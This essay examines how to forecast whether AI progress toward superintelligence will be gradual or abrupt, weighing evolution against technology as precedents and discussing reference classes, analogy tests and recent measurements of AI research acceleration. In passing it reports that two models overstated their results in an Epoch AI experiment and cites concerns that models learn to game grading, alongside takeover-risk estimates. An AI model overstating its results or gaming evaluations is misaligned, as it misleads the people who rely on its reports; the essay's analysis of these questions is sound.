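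A possible counterpart to his figure of two comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Globaia summarizes the estimate as roughly a doubling. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain what to make of it. One reader, dprkay, re-plotted the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and thought it fitted a one-off jump from a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Only a lasting change of slope would suggest feedback, and even that could come from more money and computing power.

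Tests of particular research skills have had mixed results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so if the trend was steady, they passed the best experts about four months before Opus 5.5's result. The trend apparently continued unchanged through that point, which is what Christiano would expect.

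Inventing something new was much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. This was only one problem, and most human researchers would probably have failed at it too. But a laboratory that replaced its researchers with these models would miss the occasional major idea its researchers would have had, even if its experiments became more efficient.

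In 2021, Christiano gave about a 10 percent chance that within five years a system built with known techniques could propose and test improvements to itself, and slowly get better at doing so, even with suggestions as poor as a child's. He thought the chance was much higher if developers made a serious effort. AI has roughly reached this stage, and exceeds it on some tasks. That supports his claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before the powerful kind, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose theory concerns what happens once AI can do the whole job of improving itself.

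### Where the disputants stand

AI progress so far has mostly led forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, whether or not they expect progress to come in jumps. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He judged that events were unfolding about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Sayash Kapoor, who defends the normal-technology view, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work on measuring them. Yudkowsky still holds, as he and Soares argued in their 2025 book, that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

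Christiano has become much more alarmed about how soon the danger could come. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. METR's trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol is a mild case of the same problem.

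If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double nine times in three years, growing by a factor of 512. A horizon of 17 hours would become about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time human work, without any discontinuity in the trend.

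## Why each side can pick its own precedent

Both sides expected AI to progress fairly steadily up to this point, so they still rely on precedents to forecast what happens near human level and beyond. But any event resembles many sets of past events, and each set can suggest a different forecast. Philosophers of probability have studied this problem since the nineteenth century.

### John Smith and Madeira

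In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Should John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, go?

Both figures can be correct. Suppose 100,000 Englishmen and 10,000 consumptives of all nationalities have lived in Madeira, and 1,000 people belong to both groups. The island helped 10,000 of the Englishmen and harmed 1,000 of the consumptives. It could have helped all 1,000 consumptive Englishmen, or harmed all of them, without changing either figure. The two frequencies are therefore compatible with any chance of benefit from 0 to 100 percent for people like Smith.

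Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here would be consumptive Englishmen, if such statistics exist. But each further detail, such as Smith's age or the state of his lungs, leaves fewer cases to count. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and nobody has records of the overlap.

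Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other theories of probability besides frequentism either face a version of this problem or don't explain why probabilities should guide decisions. Philosophers often treat it as a problem only for frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class. But someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide how much Smith's nationality matters. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith then has one chance given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. These don't contradict each other, but Smith still doesn't know which should decide whether he books a ticket.

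The reference class problem is easier for people who make many predictions. An insurer with a million customers can group them in several ways and see which grouping predicts claims best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem in such situations but can't solve it for an individual case. The first AI takeoff is an individual case, so if the paper is right, those tools alone can't settle which precedent to use.

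### Three classes for AI

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely it is that AI's rise will be abrupt. For classes with very few members, she can use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

AI belongs to at least three classes that have come up in this debate:

| Class | Past cases | Chance of an abrupt rise |
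|---|---|---|
| Engineered technologies | A large jump about once per thousand years of each trend | About 1% in any given decade |
| Accelerations of world output | Farming was abrupt, industry was not | (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 50% |
| New kinds of optimisation process | Life and human design were both abrupt, on Yudkowsky's account | (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75% |

The estimates range from 1 to 75 percent, even though nobody disputes the facts about the past. "Abrupt" also means something different in each row. AI Impacts measured each technology's advance in years of progress at the earlier rate, Christiano's test for world output compares doubling times, and Yudkowsky relied on his own judgement of how much changed.

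After choosing a class, the forecaster must still decide what belongs in it. In 2008 Hanson suggested that cells, sex, writing and science should also count as major changes to the process of optimisation. If the forecaster adds all four and counts none as abrupt, the 75 percent falls to 3/8, or 38 percent.

Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics, doesn't help much because no AI system has gone from human level to far beyond it in general ability. The closest cases are programs that overtook people at a single game, and they support different expectations because chess programs improved gradually while Go programs improved suddenly with AlphaGo.

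### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) responds to a blogger called taw, who had classed belief in a coming AI transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count had never come true. Hanson instead compared AI with farming and industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious comparison was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Foom Debate, Again* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people end up saying "I'm taking my reference class and going home".

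Yudkowsky would class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative". But he thought that people on every side could claim afterwards to have been right. If one AI pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, people will say that AI resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. A precedent that people can identify only after the event is useless for forecasting it.

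Yudkowsky also argues that when everyone has a different "obvious" reference class, they are probably extrapolating too far from known cases. Such disagreement is a reasonable warning sign but not a reliable one. People can disagree about a good class because some dislike its implications, and they can all agree on a bad one.

The charge applies to the evolution precedent as much as to its rivals. Choosing the rise of humans over the rise of farming is a choice of reference class, and Yudkowsky's list has only two members. He accepts this, and writes that the beginning of recursive self-improvement is neither the dawn of life nor the dawn of human intelligence. Anyone who uses the human case as evidence therefore still has to defend premise E3, because it isn't enough that evolution and AI development both produce intelligence.

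Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He sees inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and thinks the important question is how well people have tested the ideas they use. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt debate, but didn't see how to continue once someone had said that their own reference class was better because it used more familiar features. He proposed listing the events without their labels and asking how much they imply about AI. He thought that farming, described that way, implies very little.

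In the same discussion, Hanson considered past contacts between peoples the obvious guide to future contact with aliens, and thought such contact could well be violent. Another participant asked why he didn't instead extend a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improves, since he seemed to reason that way when he predicted that AIs would trade with people.

### When the outside view works

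The outside view is respected because it clearly beat detailed planning in some experiments and cases. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Yet one member knew that similar projects had taken seven to ten years and that some teams had given up. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, use the distinction between inside and outside views to explain such errors, arguing that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases.

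Yudkowsky reports two similar results. People who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did.

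In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments on world events, the best forecasters tended to start from how often similar things had happened and then adjust for the details of the case. But most of the questions concerned the next year or so, and in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

In all these successes the old cases closely resembled the new one. A student's next essay is much like her last, and one school course is much like another. Governments have also used reference classes to plan the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail, which could be compared with many earlier rail projects. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and all of them have similar causes. AI differs from farming, bridges and apes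 far more than one essay differs from another.

The experiments also corrected a known bias, people's optimism about their own plans. No comparable record shows that people who reason about the causes of an AI takeoff tend to expect too much or too little.

Hanson thinks that Yudkowsky sets the standard too high. In a 2005 email exchange, he proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) asked why Hanson shouldn't instead count predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that someone who invents a reference class after forming an opinion will also choose its members to suit that opinion. Hanson is right that comparisons can be useful without nearly identical cases, and the count of technological jumps is an example. But experiments on Christmas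 shopping provide no evidence that a forecaster should rely only on such comparisons and ignore arguments about how AI works.

### Too many methods with one name

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people extend the good reputation of reference classes to methods that don't deserve it. He found people using "outside view" for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. People used "inside view" just as loosely, and he lists one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive under both terms. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

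Kokotajlo recommends that people drop both terms and name the method they mean. He distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. To illustrate analogy, he describes someone who can't decide whether AI is more like a technology or a new intelligent species. By this standard, the evolution precedent is an analogy with one case. The technology precedent is closer to a reference class, since AI Impacts studied more than thirty trends, but it still needs an argument that AI belongs among them.

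One reviewer thought banning the terms went too far, because words such as "truth" and "capitalism" are still useful even though people misuse them. Another found the terms useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view made the reasoning sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo called the more moderate advice to ask people what they mean very sensible.

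### Hanson's rule of tested abstractions

Hanson tries to avoid arbitrary choices by using only concepts that a research community has already tested on familiar problems. In 2008 he wrote that a distant, unfamiliar subject is "just the wrong place to try new things". For AI, *Foom Debate, Again* recommends reviewing the many models of economic growth and their applications for what they imply about which factors speed up growth and when. A forecaster can then use the categories that proved useful to judge which past changes AI most resembles.

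Hanson's later essay *Vet Abstractions* describes ways to test a concept, such as checking whether claims about it hold for examples, or applying two related concepts to the same case to see whether they agree. Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they lack such testing. One commenter replied that respected communities can be wrong for centuries, as doctors were before modern medicine, and that only experiments or proofs protect a field from fashion.

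The rule limits what people can make up, but it doesn't settle which precedent to use, because biologists have tested their concepts too. Formulas for how fast a gene spreads are at least as well established as models of economic growth. Hanson can prefer the economists' models only by assuming that an AI takeoff will be mainly a process of economic growth, which is part of what he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

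Yudkowsky asked Hanson how anyone could have used the rule to predict human intelligence before it existed. Hanson answered that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So by his own account, a forecaster who follows the rule could miss the largest changes.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's remedy comes from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

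In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained what was wrong with relying on the curve. Inflation creates jobs mainly when people don't expect it, because prices then rise faster than the wages that firms have already agreed to pay, and hiring becomes cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

unemployment = 6 − ½ × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. If people expect inflation of 2 percent and the central bank lets it rise to 4, unemployment falls from 6 to 5 percent. Once workers expect 4 percent, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to 6. Getting back to 5 now takes inflation of 6 percent. The old data were accurate, but they described people who didn't expect a policy of high inflation, and the policy changed what people expected. Lucas concluded that economists should model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what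 people want and what resources they have.

Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total time for endless doublings would be

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

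Yudkowsky expects physical limits to rule out that figure. But minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it absurd to predict that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

This is a strong argument against extending a trend after its causes have changed, but it doesn't show that the change would be abrupt. If 9 of the 18 months were spent building factories and running physical experiments, faster thinking could not bring the doubling time below 9 months. Progress would at most double in speed, and the speedup would take several generations of chips.

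The Lucas critique also counts against the evolution precedent, because the old relationship between small changes and large gains may not hold once developers are aiming for those gains. This is in effect Christiano's objection to E3.

### Causal models can also be chosen to taste

Hanson replies that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same rate once computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more intelligent. His suggestion is a causal model too, and it cancels the acceleration completely. Nobody can directly observe how hard it is to improve a chip, so at first each man seems able to assume whatever difficulty his argument needs.

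If each doubling of chip speed had required twice as much research as the one before, chipmakers would have had to double their research every 18 months to stay on schedule. Yudkowsky points out that their investment grew exponentially, but more slowly than chip power. If research effort doubled only every nine years, or once every six doublings of chip speed, each doubling took about 12 percent more research than the last. For a fixed number of researchers who run on the chips they design, successive doublings would then take 18, 10.1 and 5.7 months, and endless doublings would take 41 months in total instead of 36. Progress would still accelerate, so this evidence favours Yudkowsky over Kurzweil, at least for the part of the work that faster thinking can speed up.

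Yudkowsky admits that people disagree about which causes are obvious, just as they disagree about reference classes, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He prefers causal models because he can continue the argument by checking each supposed cause against evidence. That advantage disappears when nobody can measure the cause. Nobody had measured his own *k* (the further improvement that each improvement brings) in 2008, and Pope had to assume what share of learning culture preserves. A forecaster can therefore choose such numbers as freely as a reference class.

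A causal model should also explain both the sudden rise of humans and the mostly gradual improvement of machines. Yudkowsky argues that the different histories of growth are all true, so it makes no sense to choose one as the pattern for AI or to count which is most common.

Yudkowsky and Christiano can each explain why human intelligence emerged abruptly while technology has usually improved gradually. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the brain was a new kind of optimiser and then stayed the same while technology improved. Christiano's is that engineers aim at usefulness and natural selection did not. Both explanations fit the past, but they conflict over AI. Its developers aim at usefulness, which suggests gradual progress on Christiano's account, but AI may also replace the brains that do the research, which suggests an abrupt change on Yudkowsky's.

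## Structural tests for choosing between the two precedents

Yudkowsky and Christiano expect different things from AI because they attribute the same past events to different causes. Philosophers who study analogy have developed tests for arguments like theirs. An analogy supports a prediction only if the features the two cases share produced the outcome in the known case.

### Why counting similarities fails

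In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes two requirements from the philosopher Mary Hesse that this argument fails to meet. The shared features must have a causal link to the outcome in the known case, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that link. Reid had no evidence that moons or rotation had anything to do with life.

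Extra similarities can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that Mars might have life too. Mars was a better candidate for life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, because cold makes life harder, even though Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely.

Bartha (2009) argues in *By Parallel Reasoning* that a good analogy must state a clear relationship that could also hold in the new case. A difference between the cases matters only if it would break that relationship. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes have a third dimension, but this weakens the analogy only if the proof for rectangles relies on something that boxes lack.

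A strong correlation can sometimes support a prediction when the cause is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract both. The technology precedent has some support of this kind, but the evolution precedent is based on one species, so it depends much more on an explanation of what happened.

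Yudkowsky made a similar demand in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). A computer chip adds because its designers understood addition, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. He therefore mocked people who expected a neural network to think because it resembled a brain. A later commenter on the essay wrote that this had aged poorly. Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance was a bad reason, since earthworms have neurons too. But artificial networks turned out to share something important with brains, perhaps that many simple units can learn complicated things from examples. It is hard to know in advance which shared features cause the behavior being predicted.

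### What caused the human jump, and what makes technology gradual

Christiano thinks humans rose suddenly because natural selection began to favour abilities it had neglected. Pope thinks they did so because they began passing on much more of what they learned to later generations, and *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* calls such reasons specific to evolution. Yudkowsky thinks a modest addition to an ape's mind opened up many fields at once. If Christiano or Pope is right, most of the cause is missing from AI development, but if Yudkowsky is right, AI could have the same threshold, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose. We can't yet tell from the biological evidence which explanation is right, and all three causes may have contributed.

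Gradual progress in technology has a better-tested explanation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) points out that nearly every technology combines many smaller innovations and usually works fairly well without some of them. If developers will be able to do something well a year from now, they can usually do it slightly less well five weeks earlier. The technology as a whole therefore improves smoothly, even though each innovation may go abruptly from useless to working.

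The essay gives two exceptions. The first is a problem that few people are working on, where one group can make several breakthroughs before anyone else notices, as the Wright brothers did. The second is a technology that is useless until every part is in place. The essay's example is the atomic bomb, which it says would have been mostly useless metal if physicists had been unable to simulate an implosion. That is too strong, because the Manhattan Project also built the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which fired one piece of uranium into another and needed no implosion.

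AI attracts enormous effort, so according to the essay, the main question in the dispute is whether an AI that lacks one important ability is still useful. The essay uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of missing abilities, which includes language comprehension, cumulative learning and managing one's own mental activity. Christiano would expect an AI good at most of these but poor at one to be fairly capable, while Yudkowsky's colleagues would expect it to be far less capable. Today's models understand language well but retain little of what they learn at work, and people already find them very useful. This favours Christiano, though it doesn't rule out a large gain when the last important ability arrives.

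### Six tests for AI

The explanations above suggest six questions about AI. The answers differ for the weights of a single model, the recipe developers use to train it, and the research field that produces such recipes.

| Test | Evolution before humans | Weights | Recipe | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the search keep the same aim? | No, according to Christiano | Yes, but the aim is a measured score | Mostly | Mostly |
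| Can it look ahead? | No | No | Partly, through small trial runs | Yes, through investment |
| Does it keep and share learning? | Very little, according to Pope | Kept in training, mostly lost in use | Yes, in code and papers | Partly, despite secrecy |
| Is there an overhang? | Probably | Possibly, in unused abilities | Unknown | Yes, in chips and money |
| Do many rivals search the same ground? | Few, and they couldn't copy each other | No, each run has one model | Many on language models, few on alternatives | Yes |
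| Do gains improve the search itself? | Hardly | A little | Increasingly | Increasingly |

A consistent goal, foresight, shared learning and many competitors make progress more gradual. An overhang makes a jump more likely. Gains that improve the search process accelerate progress, but they cause a jump only if they begin suddenly.

Training the weights, like natural selection, involves no foresight, while the recipe and the field have most of the features that make technology gradual. But adding up the answers would repeat Reid's mistake, because one overhang could matter more than everything else in the table.

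Several of the answers are controversial. Ngo doubts that developers' aim is steady, because they can reward only what they can measure. Yudkowsky doubts that investors look ahead very well. Mowshowitz and Byrnes dispute how much Pope's point about lost learning explains.

Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) also disputes how far the evolution of the brain resembles the design of an AI. It says the comparison holds only if an automated search finds the AI, the search does most of the design work, and the resulting AI can think without further help from the search. Byrnes expected at most two of these conditions to be met.

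His reason is that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Testing a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the algorithm works by a few fairly simple principles, and people had designed every well-known example. This is a good reason to judge weights and recipes separately. It has become less decisive since 2021 because AI systems now propose changes to training code, though mostly to designs that people began.

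### A missing algorithm

Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of AI development, yet he expects an abrupt takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that language models will never match it. Once researchers find it, he expects them to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence. By his estimate, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. He also guesses that training such a system to human level would take about the computing power of one gaming graphics card.

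If he is right, the recipe column should show a huge overhang, because the world already has far more chips than the new algorithm would need. The number of rivals working on language models would also offer little reassurance, because they would be pursuing the wrong approach.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which show that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the missing algorithm only in the way that search engines do. If they can help more than that, the laboratories that run the most of them are more likely than a small team to find the algorithm.

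Another possible overhang has already shrunk without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggested that an AI that suddenly learned to understand language could read every existing book. Language models gained this ability over several generations, and each generation made better use of the books than the last.

People also disagree about when AI will improve the search itself. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the loop would make other people's estimates of its limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan see no single moment when such a loop would begin. Neither precedent contains such a loop, so the question is hard to answer from either.

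### Gradual evolution and inventors who leap

There is a case for associating evolution with gradual improvement and technology with sudden jumps, the reverse of the usual view. Natural selection can get from one kind of animal to another only through small genetic changes, and the animals in between must survive and reproduce. Gradient descent also works through small changes, in its case to a model's weights. Inventors have no such restriction. Nobody made an aeroplane by gradually modifying a carriage, or an atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. On this argument, the next great advance in AI may come from a neglected line of research, even if current models are improving smoothly.

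The argument is right about designs, but a new design often brings no jump in performance. Guns did not develop from crossbows, and early guns were worse. By the fifteenth century the arquebus, a long gun, did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Cars did not develop from horses either, and around 1910 they were only a little better. A new design usually starts out worse than the old one, and people switch when it becomes slightly better. LED lamps, for example, improved enormously from their first versions, but the efficiency of the best available lamp of any kind rose much more smoothly.

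Still, at least five of the ten large jumps that AI Impacts confirmed came from a new kind of device or material: the first transatlantic telegraph, the aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, the long-range missile and the ceramic superconductor. The *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge were much bigger versions of things people already built. Nobody has counted how many new designs arrived without a jump, so these cases can't show how likely a new design is to produce one.

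The size of a change in design is a poor guide to the size of its effects. Humans arose through small changes in design that enormously changed what the animal could do, while cars were a completely new design that at first offered only a small gain over horses. The reversed argument therefore doesn't by itself make a jump in AI much more likely.

AI's history includes both small and large changes. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists only about six landmarks on the way to modern language models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason at length in 2024. One of them is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. It was less of a leap than it looks, because its central mechanism, attention, had already improved machine translation three years earlier. Models' accuracy at predicting text also shows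 no clear jump when transformers arrived, though it may have begun to improve faster.

Many smaller changes can add up to a large gain. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, programmers cut the time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations. On average, each made training faster by a factor of

15^(1/21) = 1.14,

or 14 percent. Machine translation changed more abruptly. From 2014, neural networks quickly overtook elaborate systems that people had designed by hand. Something similar could happen to language models, but it would have to beat a technology that now receives far more money and attention than translation did.

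Evolution also provides some evidence that intelligence can be reached gradually. Natural selection can't redesign a brain from scratch, so each stage along the way must have been good enough to survive. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* considers this only a weak reason to expect gradual AI progress, because developers may find an easier path that evolution could not take.

### Mixing the two forecasts

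A forecaster who can't choose between the precedents might use both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evolution precedent implies a 60 percent chance of a jump and the technology precedent implies 5 percent. If she gives evolution a weight of *w*, her forecast is

60*w* + 5(1 − *w*) percent.

| Weight on evolution | Weight on technology | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10.5% |
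| 25% | 75% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 54.5% |

If the two precedents get equal weight, evolution contributes 30 of the 32.5 percentage points. It contributes more than half of the total whenever its weight is above one in thirteen. So someone who accepts the 60 percent figure and thinks evolution is a rather poor but not hopeless comparison should still take a jump seriously.

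The technology figure of 5 percent is the best documented, but it has the least influence on the forecast. With equal weights, varying it from 1 to 10 percent would move the forecast only from 30.5 to 35 percent, while varying the evolution figure from 20 to 80 percent would move it from 12.5 to 42.5 percent. More research on bridges and ships would make the 5 percent more precise, but it would hardly change the forecast unless it also showed how much AI resembles bridges and ships.

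The human case also doesn't justify a figure as precise as 60 percent. Some analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin wrote that his analogy with animal breeding, along with what biologists knew about variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He then tested the theory against many facts. The rise of humans similarly shows that a jump is possible, but forecasters need other evidence to estimate how likely one is.

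An average also assumes that AI will follow one precedent or the other, whereas AI has some of the causes behind each. Suppose the 60 percent is the chance that intelligence has a threshold, and the 5 percent is the chance that competition among developers fails to smooth it out. If a jump requires both, and they are independent, its probability is

0.60 × 0.05 = 3 percent.

If the two precedents instead describe separate ways for a jump to happen, and either is enough, the probability is

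1 − (0.40 × 0.95) = 62 percent.

The same two numbers can therefore give 3, 32.5 or 62 percent, depending on how the causes combine. How they combine matters more than small adjustments to the weights, and a forecaster can determine it only by asking what each cause would do in AI development.

### If AI belongs to neither class

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Hanson writes that Yudkowsky said that nothing is similar enough to advanced AI for analogy to be useful. If that is true, every choice of weights in the table is wrong, because the weights of the two classes always total 100 percent and neither class includes AI.

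The forecaster could set aside some probability for this. Suppose she gives 35 percent to each precedent and 30 percent to neither. The two precedents then contribute

0.35 × 60 + 0.35 × 5 = 22.75 percentage points.

The remaining 30 percent could add from 0 to 30 percentage points, so her forecast is between about 23 and 53 percent. She can narrow that range only with a theory of what AI would do if it resembled neither apes nor earlier machines.

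Some of AI's features fall outside both classes. A company can make thousands of exact copies of a trained model and give all of them an improvement it made to one. Apes could not copy a clever individual, and manufacturers could copy an engine but not the engineer who designed it. Copying could make progress more gradual by spreading each gain quickly, or more abrupt by putting a new ability to work everywhere at once.

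A mixture of the two precedents also estimates only the chance of a jump, not how fast AI will improve without one. That rate matters a great deal if AI is speeding up its own development. Forecasters sometimes look to biology for growth rates as well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* mentions fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply very quickly, but Epoch AI considers it, by itself, weak evidence about AI.

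The philosopher John Norton argues that particular facts about the new case, rather than any general rule about similarity, justify an analogy. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that they were mountaintops. The inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth, even though the two differ in other ways. For AI, the corresponding facts include how useful incomplete systems are and how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. Researchers can measure both directly, although the measurements so far come from systems that depend on people.
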